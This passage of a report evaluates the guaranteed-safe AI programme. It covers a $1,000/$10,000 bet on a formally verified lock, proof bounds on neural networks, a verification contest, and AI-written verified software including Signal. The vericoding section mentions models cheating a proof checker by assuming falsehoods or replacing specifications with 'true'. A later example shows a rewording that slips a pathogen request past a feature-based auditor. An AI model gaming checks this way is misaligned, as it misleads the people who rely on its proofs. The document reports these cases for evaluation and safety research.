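The lock probably appealed to both because it has few moving parts and only one unwanted event, opening for somebody without the key, yet it is a physical object that skilled people will attack. Somebody might at least be able to draft a world model and a safety specification for it. Hatfield-Dodds contrasted such cases with a biology laboratory, and challenged readers to write a world model and specification that would prevent unsafe outcomes there without also stopping the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biosecurity.

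The two men staked $1,000 of Goldhaber's money against $10,000 of Hatfield-Dodds's. The bet can end in four ways.

| Outcome | Condition | Goldhaber | Hatfield-Dodds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualifying lock | At the end of 2026 there is no formally verified design, or the design does not prove that the lock resists mechanical picking, or fewer than three consistent copies exist | Loses $1,000 | Wins $1,000 |
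| The lock fails | Somebody picks it by the end of 2027 | Loses $1,000 | Wins $1,000 |
| The lock holds | By the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed | Wins $10,000 | Loses $10,000 |
| Neutral | It is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or nobody made a credible attempt to pick one | Gives $500 to charity | Gives $5,000 to charity |

Goldhaber at first objected to the rule about three copies, since a single prototype would already be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock someone can make only once is not a practical lock. Spare copies would also help if an attacker bent a part during a contest so that even the right key no longer worked. Goldhaber accepted this. Hatfield-Dodds suggested the neutral outcome for such a partial attempt. However, his first draft gave him the win whenever there were fewer than three copies, so a damaged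 prototype could still cause an argument.

Hatfield-Dodds added two conditions. The design must allow at least a thousand distinct keys, all covered by the proof, though nobody has to manufacture a lock for each. Attackers must also be able to study the design beforehand, as they can with ordinary locks, whose schematics are widely known. A lock that survived only because its workings were secret would not show that the design was better. He had in mind something like an open challenge at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, for the expert attempts.

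The arbiter is Raemon, who is independent of both parties and belongs to the team behind LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place. If Raemon is unavailable, the decision passes to a majority vote or a nominee of Lightcone, the organization that runs the forum. Raemon accepted but expected to defer to a vote of the Lightcone team in practice, because of limited knowledge of the field.

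The bet has two dates, a failure condition and an outside judge, and these answer three of the report's five questions better than anything on either list. An advocate and a critic negotiated these terms in a handful of comments.

### What counts as picking

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The equivalent specification for a lock is that nobody can open it without the key. People in the discussion found gaps in the lock specification almost immediately.

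One commenter asked about a custom device that does no damage but works in a way that would surprise a traditional lock-picker. The commenter assumed that using it should count as picking, but that using a robot arm to take the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket should not. Another asked whether a key-shaped object with pressure sensors and cuts whose depth can be adjusted electronically is a pick or a key.

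The answer matters because of how locks can be picked. In a common pin-tumbler lock, springs push down a row of pins, each cut through at some height. The right key lifts every cut to the same line, which lets the cylinder turn. Five pins with six possible heights each allow 6⁵, or 7,776, different keys. But small manufacturing errors make the pins catch one at a time under a slight turning force, so a picker can set each pin separately, in at most 5 × 6 = 30 trials.

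Omohundro's remedy is to separate the part of the lock that senses the key's pattern from the part that checks whether the pattern is right. The attacker can then reach only the sensing part, which contains no information about the correct key. If the separation is perfect, the attacker learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong, and has to try whole keys.

The bet's minimum of a thousand keys may not be enough. An adjustable key that tries one pattern every ten seconds would get through all of them in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. If the proof shows only that no tool can learn anything about the key from the lock, it could be valid and someone could still open the lock in an afternoon. To prevent this, the designers would have to allow many more keys, slow the lock down, or make it jam after a few wrong tries. But if it jams, a vandal could lock out the owner.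 Tegmark and Omohundro noted the same danger for devices that disable themselves when they detect tampering.

The definition also has to specify what an attacker can do to the metal. Omohundro pointed out that any formal security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and that an adversary may work at a deeper level of physics than the model covers. Engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, for example, but the models fail if somebody has tampered with the beams' manufacture. His example from computing is Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, even though the chip's digital logic may be correct. A lock's designers would have to decide whether to model heat, vibration and magnets. They would also need a proof that holds for every lock within the manufacturing tolerances, since no real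 copy matches the drawing exactly.

One participant proposed agreeing on a definition of picking before making the bet. Another replied that any specification will have holes its writers did not foresee, so finding a solid definition is a large part of the project, and the arbiter should judge whether the one used in the proof is adequate. The bet has no definition of its own, which was the practical choice. The commenter with experience in cryptography had reason to expect trouble with the definition, having seen researchers take decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler.

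The bet would depend on people judging whether the proof had shown the right thing. Its final test would be empirical, with experts attacking the lock to see whether it opens.

### The odds and the state of the bet

Goldhaber could take the bet without thinking an unpickable lock was likely, because he stood to win $10,000 and lose only $1,000. If there were no neutral outcome, he would break even on average with a 1/11 chance of winning, or about 9.1 per cent.

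Winning the bet requires four things: a verified design, three copies, a credible attack, and a lock that survives it. If each has a 55 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.55⁴, or about 9.2 per cent. So someone who thought each step slightly more likely than not would be almost exactly at the break-even point.

The neutral outcome changes the calculation a little for Goldhaber and a lot for Hatfield-Dodds. If its probability is n and both men count a donation as a loss, Goldhaber breaks even when his probability of winning, w, is (1 − n/2)/11, which is about 8.2 per cent when n is 20 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds would give up $5,000 in the neutral outcome, so he would lose money on average if n were above one in six, even if Goldhaber had no chance of winning. He would therefore have a good reason to make sure that somebody attacks any lock that gets built. On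 the same assumptions, both men would prefer an attack to the neutral outcome if the lock's chance of surviving the attack were between about 5 and 54 per cent.

In a later post, made between early 2025 and July 2026, Goldhaber told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project linking software and physical hardware to start in the previous six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was still unsure how much help from AI alone might achieve. The bet breaks even at 9.1 per cent, so it would still slightly favour his side if his estimate were between 9.1 and 10 per cent, but not if it were lower.

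As of 21 July 2026, nobody had posted a verified lock or a resolution of the bet in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's list. As of 5 December 2026, 26 days remain before the first deadline. Unless a team has been working out of public view, Hatfield-Dodds will win at the end of the month, and there will be no lock for the picking contest planned for 2027.

### What a loss would show

Hatfield-Dodds had predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or under attack. The bet pays the same in each case. He had also offered to discuss making the bet count only if a team registered an attempt, but the final terms have no such condition. Goldhaber could therefore lose on 31 December because nobody tried to build the lock, even if the idea is sound.

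An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the method can produce such a lock. A funder pays a competent team to try, and the observer gives the team a 70 per cent chance of success if the method works and no chance if it does not. If the team fails, the observer's belief in the method should fall from 50 per cent to 0.3/1.3, or about 23 per cent. Suppose instead that nobody pays, and that the chance of a team trying on its own is 20 per cent if the method works and 5 per cent if it does not. If nobody tries, the observer's belief should fall only to 0.8/1.75, or about 46 per cent.

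Critics can argue that the silence means more than this. Omohundro saw no huge barriers, and thought that locks immune to purely mechanical attacks would bring "tremendous benefit", because many front doors can be opened with a filed-down key and a tap from a mallet. If he were right about both, someone should be building the lock. Dickson makes the same argument about missing examples on a larger scale.

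There are other possible explanations for the silence, though. The market may not pay much for an unpickable lock, because a burglar can break a window instead. The bet itself gave nobody a strong reason to start, since ten thousand dollars would cover little of the engineering and machining. Advocates may also have been following the advice to wait for better AI tools.

That last explanation has become weaker. AI systems now prove properties of real software, as the work on 123 open-source libraries showed, but no lock has appeared. Better provers were evidently not enough to start the project. Somebody would also have had to model the mechanics, define the attacks and machine the parts. This fits Dickson's view that modelling and specification cause the delay, but only loosely, because there is no failed model to examine.

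If the deadline passes without a lock, the loss will count more heavily against the programme as a community than against its method. Goldhaber and Omohundro published the project in August 2024, and a leading critic called it a great proposal and put $10,000 behind a test of it. Advocates will have left unused the clearest physical test anyone had agreed to. That will deprive people of evidence about whether the approach works, and it will support the complaint that the programme does not produce near-term evidence even where it could.

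A win would have meant more, within limits. If the lock had resisted well-informed experts, it would have shown that a world model, a specification and a proof can together describe a physical object well enough for a guarantee to hold against skilled human attackers. Advocates could then have pointed to a guarantee about hardware, which Dickson said they lacked. But the terms don't require a frontier model. One might have helped design the lock or find the proof, but engineers could have won without it. The attackers would also have been people with a few days and a bag of tools, whereas the central claim concerns AI systems that may find attacks no person would think of.

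## Proofs about neural networks themselves

A lock is a roundabout way to test a theory of AI safety. Critics could ask for a more direct test, such as proving something useful about a trained neural network and then doing the same for larger ones. Project 3 on Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 list came closest to this. Its goal was to produce formal specifications of all the popular statistical and machine-learning methods, with provable bounds on how they behave. Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against both this project and the lock, but nobody accepted.

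### Interval bounds

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. In a common design, called ReLU, it then replaces a negative total with zero. One can prove something about every input in a range by applying the same arithmetic to the whole range.

Suppose a neuron computes 2u − 3v, where u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2u lies in [0.8, 1.2] and 3v in [0.3, 0.9]. The smallest difference is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The neuron then replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies in [0, 0.9]. If the specification requires the output not to exceed 1, this arithmetic proves that the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

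The intervals first become too wide in the next layer, where neurons combine numbers that depend on the same inputs. Steve Omohundro's example is x − x, with x anywhere in [0, 1]. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. It gets the lower end by subtracting the highest second term from the lowest first term (0 − 1), and the upper end by subtracting the lowest from the highest (1 − 0). The result is correct because it contains 0, but it is far too wide because the method keeps only the ends of each interval and doesn't record that both terms are the same number.

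One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. With 1,000 pieces, each piece gives an answer between −0.001 and 0.001. But a network with five inputs, each cut into 1,000 pieces, needs 10¹⁵ calculations. A better remedy is to carry formulas instead of numbers, so that x − x cancels. The best current verifiers keep an upper and a lower straight-line formula for each neuron, and split the problem only where these are too loose. They can split on the inputs, or on whether a ReLU neuron outputs zero. With 300 ReLU neurons, splitting on the neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, though a good verifier usually needs very few of them.

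Depth makes loose bounds much worse. If each layer doubles the width of the interval, an initial width of 0.001 grows to about 1 after 10 layers, about 1,000 after 20, and more than one million after 30. If the network's output stays between −20 and 20 in practice, the bound becomes vacuous around the fifteenth layer.

Real errors rarely grow like that, because many of them cancel. A neuron that adds 10,000 numbers, each wrong by 0.001 in a random direction, will typically be wrong by about 0.1, but it will be wrong by 10 if all the errors point the same way. A proof has to allow for 10 unless somebody can show that this never happens.

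Developers could instead train networks whose layers cannot amplify an error by more than a fixed factor. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this does not suit language models. The limits still compound from layer to layer into an overly pessimistic estimate of the error, and they weaken the attention mechanism, which a language model uses to weight some earlier words far more heavily than others.

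### The bet on project 3

Hatfield-Dodds expected project 3 to fail, at least with "nontrivial bounds", because of the hardware. The graphics processors that run large models may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. Because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, the sum 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. Different machines also use different number formats.

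Omohundro did not think this was a serious obstacle. In the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, he wrote that the number formats are precisely defined and that a proof needs only an enclosure, a range guaranteed to contain every result the hardware could produce.

Another commenter replied that for a model such as Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, the intervals would "blow up massively" and the bounds would be vacuous. Avoiding this would require assuming that rounding errors are random. The commenter also argued that an adversary who controlled the order of the sums could probably steer the model into dangerous behaviour. In that case a better verifier would not help, because the statement to be proved would be false.

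Omohundro agreed that simple intervals can grow very wide, citing x − x. He listed the known remedies and expected advanced AI provers to find much tighter bounds. But he conceded that bounding a large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, might not be fruitful. He preferred his gatekeeper scheme, in which the proof covers the AI's output rather than the AI itself. In his view, an AI that cannot supply such a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

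The commenter thought this rule "near certain to be cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use. That objection is economic, and better bounds on networks would not address it.

The bet would have needed a definition of "nontrivial". *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a non-vacuous bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for a compressed version of the language model LLaMA 2, which stores each weight in two bits. Such a bound limits how badly a model does on average on new text from the same source as its training data. It holds with high probability and does not cover the worst input an attacker could find. Goldhaber could have pointed to it as a nontrivial bound on a large model, and Hatfield-Dodds could have answered that it had little to do with safety.

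### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability might supply the missing knowledge of how errors combine. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a toy problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

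Running a model on every input is a proof, but a very long one. To shorten it, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so it attends mostly to the largest number and copies that to the output. The researchers also proved that a model of this type must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, so most cases don't need to be checked.

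They wrote 102 proof strategies in all. The table gives five, with the amount of computation as a measure of the proof's length.

| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | About 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Checks only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bounds parts of the model separately, with a correction for what they share | About 2 million | 70.2% |
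| Does the same without the correction | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| Uses a crude approximation for one path through the model | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is a success because it is about four million times shorter than the first and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof's bound is vacuous, although the models are just as accurate as before. For proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds where the explanation matched the model more closely.

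The researchers ran into the same obstacle as interval bounds do. They replaced three of the model's matrices with simple approximations, each of which was close. But they could not explain why the small errors did not build up, so they had to assume the worst combination, which gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that for many networks no short explanation exists. Arguing about typical errors instead of the worst ones could avoid the problem, but it would give up the strict guarantee.

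Their models also lacked parts that ordinary language models have. Accuracy is an average, so a model with a proved accuracy of 99.9 per cent on this task could still fail on more than 16,000 inputs, and an attacker would choose those inputs.

The follow-up work has stayed far from frontier models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds, for proofs of the same length, on networks that had learned group operations, a generalized kind of arithmetic. It also outlines how one could "in principle" build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into readable features. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound. This use is valuable, but it does not require certifying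 a large model.

### The verification competition

Another research community works on verifiers that need no human explanation of the network. It has held an annual contest since 2020. The latest round, in July 2026, had eleven teams (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

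Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier must prove the property or produce an input that violates it. It gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

The networks range from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and the contest included 18 problems about it. Some of these problems allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow a small change to all 150,528 colour values. The task is to determine whether any allowed change can make the network misclassify the picture. The absence of any such change is called local robustness, and it is the most common kind of property in the contest. A proof of local robustness covers only the allowed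 changes to one picture.

Even for small pictures, making such proofs possible reduces a network's accuracy. One benchmark uses networks that their developers trained to be easy to verify, on a standard collection of pictures in ten classes. If each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2, the standard-width network classifies 83.5 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the verifier can guarantee the result for 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to 8, a network of the same design classifies 57.2 per cent correctly, and the guarantee covers 35.5 per cent. Nobody would accept an error rate above 40 per cent in a deployed picture classifier to get a guarantee about slightly altered colours.

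Transformers are harder to verify. The contest's dedicated transformer problems use image models with about 70,000 weights and two or three layers, which the designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. The safeNLP problems are about language, but the network under test has only about 4,000 weights. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network then classifies it, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proof covers the small network on a box of number lists around known rephrasings of a sentence, but not the language model or any rephrasing whose numbers fall outside the box.

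A frontier model did help build one of the verifiers in the contest. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no wrong answers. Some older verifiers did worse, including NeuralSAT, which came fourth and had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers name proof certificates as a long-term goal but do not yet require one when a verifier reports that a property holds, so anyone who relies on such a result has to trust a large and complicated program.

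Hatfield-Dodds's worry about rounding also arose in this contest. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run with rounding, so the two can disagree when an output lies very close to the limit. For the 2026 round, they specified which software version decides such cases and created a separate category for counterexamples that miss the limit by less than 0.0001. These rules make the contest fair, but a deployed network may run on other software.

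The contest is a better test than anything on the advocates' lists when judged by the report's first three questions. It is held every year, a verifier can fail on any problem, and the organizers run the verifiers themselves. But nobody has promised that the contest will reach networks of a given size by a given year, and the properties it checks are far from the harms that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to prevent.

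### Neural controllers

The contest problems closest to guaranteed-safe AI involve networks that control or advise machines, because those proofs also need a model of the machine. The oldest example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 weights. When researchers first checked the ten ACAS Xu properties, a single check could take days and some never finished, whereas the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each.

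The cersyve problems come from nine standard control tasks. In each, a network marks out a set of safe states, as the 960-litre line did for the water tank. The verifier must show that every state in the set respects the safety limit and that the system never leaves the set. The proof must cover the whole bounded range of states, not only the neighbourhoods of a few examples. But the tasks have only two to six state variables, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights.

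Another set of problems concerns a four-rotor drone that moves in two dimensions. The verifier has to show that an energy-like quantity keeps falling until the drone settles. The 275-weight network includes a small learned approximation of the drone's motion. The theorem is about that approximation, so somebody would still have to measure how far a real drone departs from it. Proving that a simulated drone comes to rest falls far short of the proof about a real drone that would refute Andrew Dickson.

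Cameras add a further difficulty because nobody can write down the set of all pictures a camera might take. One set of problems, for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, uses a second network to draw the view from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and two represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then cover every combination of the four numbers, but the proof does not cover any view that the second network never draws.

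Another set of problems concerns power grids, where networks with up to 680,000 weights predict how to run a grid. The verifier checks that the predictions respect limits on voltage, generation and the load on each line, within a tolerance, when demand varies a little. The designers admit that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. Still, this is an early version of the grid certificate that advocates want, and the proof is about the network itself. If the designers made the variations realistic and each year published the largest grid they could certify, outsiders could follow the programme's progress on a problem that matters.

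### Language models and the frontier

As of December 2026, nobody has published a proof of a useful safety property of a frontier model. Developers of the strongest models do not disclose their sizes, but Llama 3, public since 2024, has 405 billion weights, about 2,900 times as many as the largest network in the verification contest. The number of possible inputs is also a difficulty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten pieces, so any proof about all of them has to exploit some structure in the model or in the inputs.

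The most advanced work on language models concerns parts of old, small ones. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. They proved that, for some prompts, a particular component of the first layer keeps its attention on the same word when the numbers representing the input change slightly. The largest changes they tried were about 3 to 7 per cent of the distance from one word piece to its nearest neighbour, so the result does not cover replacing even one word. For later layers, the method relies on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so those results are strong evidence, not strict proofs. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, each sample took about 45 minutes.

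Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied something closer to a safety tool. Researchers often read a language model's "features" from a simpler stand-in network, because the model's own neurons are hard to interpret. In one example, a small change of wording shifted the features for a request from growing a pathogen to workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. Ladner and Althoff proved limits, layer by layer, on how far the stand-in can differ from GPT-2 under such rewording. By retraining one stand-in, they lowered the limit they could prove by about 90 per cent. They could not cover all the layers in a single proof, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

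They also found that GPT-2 itself changes its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases where one word is swapped for a synonym. GPT-2 is therefore not robust to such swaps, and no verifier could prove that it is. Part of the difficulty lies in the models, so developers who want proofs may have to train models differently and accept some loss of ability, as the makers of verifiable image classifiers do.

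For current large models, the nearest thing to a safety theorem proves that harm is possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes one prompt and searches for harmful answers, using a classifier or a human to decide what counts as harmful. Because a model assigns an exact probability to every answer, finding one harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and another with 0.00005 proves that the total chance of harm is at least 0.00015. A safety guarantee needs an upper limit, which would require knowledge of all the answers that the search missed. The paper instead uses sampling to get an upper limit that holds with high confidence. If 1,000 sampled answers in a row are harmless, the chance of harm on that prompt is below about 0.5 per cent, with at least 99 per cent confidence.

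*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the main verification methods work only on small networks so far, and that most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, come with no provable guarantee. But it predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights, though it gives no date. A team that agrees could easily turn this prediction into a milestone. It could promise to prove by the end of 2027 that an open model's most likely reply to each of 100 dangerous requests remains a refusal after any swap of synonyms from a published list. The model would have a billion weights, and an outside judge would choose the requests.

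## AI systems that write software with proofs

A frontier model that is far too large to be formally verified can still write proofs about programs. Researchers often test this skill publicly on current models, so the charge that guaranteed-safe AI offers nothing checkable is weakest here. It is less obvious that the results have much to do with AI safety.

### Specifications in, proofs out

In the task Tegmark calls vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must return a program together with a proof that passes a checker. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever code the model writes.

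Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. They might write the Dafny specification below, which requires only that no number in the result is larger than a later one.

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (t: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |t| ==> t[i] <= t[j]
{
  t := [];
}
```

The body of this program ignores the input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the program. Requiring the result to be as long as the input would not help much, because a list of zeros would then pass. The specification needs this second line:

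```
  ensures multiset(t) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset is a collection in which repetitions count but order does not. The new line therefore requires the result to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. Together, the two lines allow only one correct answer for each input, so both useless programs fail.

A model could now write insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into place among those already sorted. For the proof, it has to state a loop invariant, a fact that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that after k steps, the output is in order and contains exactly the first k numbers. This holds at the start, when k is 0 and the output is empty, and each insertion preserves it. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant is the same as the specification. Finding loop invariants is often the hard part of the work.

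Even the repaired specification leaves out speed. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would satisfy it, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. At a billion a second, trying them all would take 77 years.

### The benchmark and its scores

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues including Tegmark, collects 12,504 specifications in three languages, of which 6,174 are new. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, pass most of the logical steps to an automatic solver. Lean, which mathematicians also use, needs a more explicit proof.

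The team tested nine general-purpose models from 2025 without special training. A script inserted each model's answer into the file, searched for known ways of cheating and ran the checker. One way to cheat is to tell the checker to assume something false, from which any statement follows. Another is to replace the requirement with the word "true". After a failure, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to five attempts for most tasks and ten for the hardest set.

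| Language | Specifications left after quality checks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (Rust) | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 6,368 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean percentages exclude 4,006 specifications from one source, which were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. At least one model solved 41.8 per cent of those.

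In his 2025 talk, Tegmark gave the figures in the last column. Pooling nine models is a fair measure of what people can achieve, because a user can run all nine and keep whatever the checker accepts. But it is a misleading measure of progress. The rise from 68 to 96 per cent in a year on DafnyBench, an older test, compares a single model in 2024 with the pooled models in 2025. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent, so the failure rate for single models fell from 32 to 11 per cent, which is still a large improvement. DafnyBench is also easier than vericoding. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the model gets a finished program and only has to restore the missing hints that the verifier needs.

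Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of the successful answers, five for each language and source. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, like the first sorting example, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. So in roughly one success out of four, the model had proved something other than what the task's original author intended, even though the checker had worked correctly.

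Most tasks in the benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models succeeded less often as their solutions grew longer. Later tests were designed to be harder or more uniform. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. It reports success rates for frontier models of 40.3 per cent in Dafny, by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 24.7 per cent in Verus and 7.8 per cent in Lean. The tasks differ from those used in 2025, so these scores don't show that models had become worse. They confirm that a result in Dafny is a poor guide to performance in Lean. *VeriBench* (2026) starts from ordinary Python code, so the model must also produce the formal version of the program. The reason it gives is that earlier benchmarks tested isolated parts of the job.

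The easier tasks no longer need a frontier model. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* (2026) reports translating 26 of the Dafny specifications into SPARK, a language for high-reliability software. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 25 of them on a desktop computer. The test rejects any answer that gives the prover nothing to check, because such an answer was once accepted by mistake.

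### From exercises to Signal

Work on real software moved faster than you would expect from the benchmark scores. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The AI then proved that decompression recovers the original data at every compression level, for inputs of up to about a gigabyte. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and was promoting the language, but anyone can check the proof.

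The zlib theorem has a gap like the one in the sorting example. It does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy it. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, which supplied some of the evidence that the proof did not.

In another project, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, reports that the 39,000-line project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

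The project closest to a public promise is the verification of Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Tegmark said in his talk that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying it and that it would be the "first ever formally verified messaging app", but he gave no date. In April 2026, the foundation and Lean FRO turned the work into a public challenge called Signal Shot. Bhargavan (2026) reported on it from the launch in Paris in *Software Verification in Lean*. The plan was to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean with the tool Aeneas and then prove it correct with AI help. Slides by Tegmark (2026) show software that links each Rust function to its proof and lists every step that the project accepts without proof. In June, Lean FRO was still describing Signal Shot as a moonshot.

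Google DeepMind then completed a large part of the job in a different way. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), published on 10 November 2026, presents proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a break-in. The proofs cover the machine code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

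The project took four weeks, according to reports collected in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). Researchers used several models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They found no new flaws in the code they examined. The team also ran the system on old versions of Signal with flaws that its developers had since fixed. The system identified those flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified.

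That last test is good evidence that the specifications were not empty, since a specification like the first one for sorting would have accepted the old, broken versions. It is also a rare case of a team publicly running a test that its method could have failed. But because the test used known flaws, it can show only that the specifications exclude mistakes people had already found.

The proofs cover only a small program built around libsignal for one-to-one messages, according to *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026). They omit group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side channels, which leak information through things like timing (*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, 2026). If a phone generated predictable keys, a stranger could read the messages even though every theorem would still be true.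 Tegmark's verified messaging app therefore does not exist yet, although the hardest cryptographic part of it arguably does.

### The forecasts of August 2024

Three statements in Goldhaber and Omohundro's project document are specific enough to check against what happened. One was a forecast, which Omohundro also gave Dickson, that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Nobody defined "PhD level", but the forecast was right on any reasonable reading. By August 2025, according to Bursuc and colleagues, a system called Seed-Prover could prove 78.1 per cent of the past mathematics olympiad problems that people had formalised. By November 2026, DeepMind's agents had produced machine-checked security proofs for the unmodified code of a widely used protocol, which no human team had done.

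Goldhaber and Omohundro's forecast that by 2026 an AI tool "may be able to" produce a verified controller for an industrial process in an afternoon is harder to grade. An afternoon is now plenty for a single function of under 100 lines, but the published cases of whole systems took weeks. That comparison is a little unfair to the forecast, which assumes a finished specification, whereas the four weeks for Signal included writing the specifications. However, DeepMind's agents were verifying software that already existed, and none of these projects controlled an industrial process. The forecast was right about small programs, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for the kind of system it described.

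The boldest prediction was that in 2025 groups would adapt Llama 4, then Meta's next open model, to generate verified software, that the model would spread widely, and that "the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear". This did not happen. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a language used by about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The flaws were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Details leaked before the planned announcement, and several security companies saw attempted attacks before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*).

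AI did help here, but not in the way the scenario described. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Verified replacements were supposed to end this cycle of finding and patching bugs in old code.

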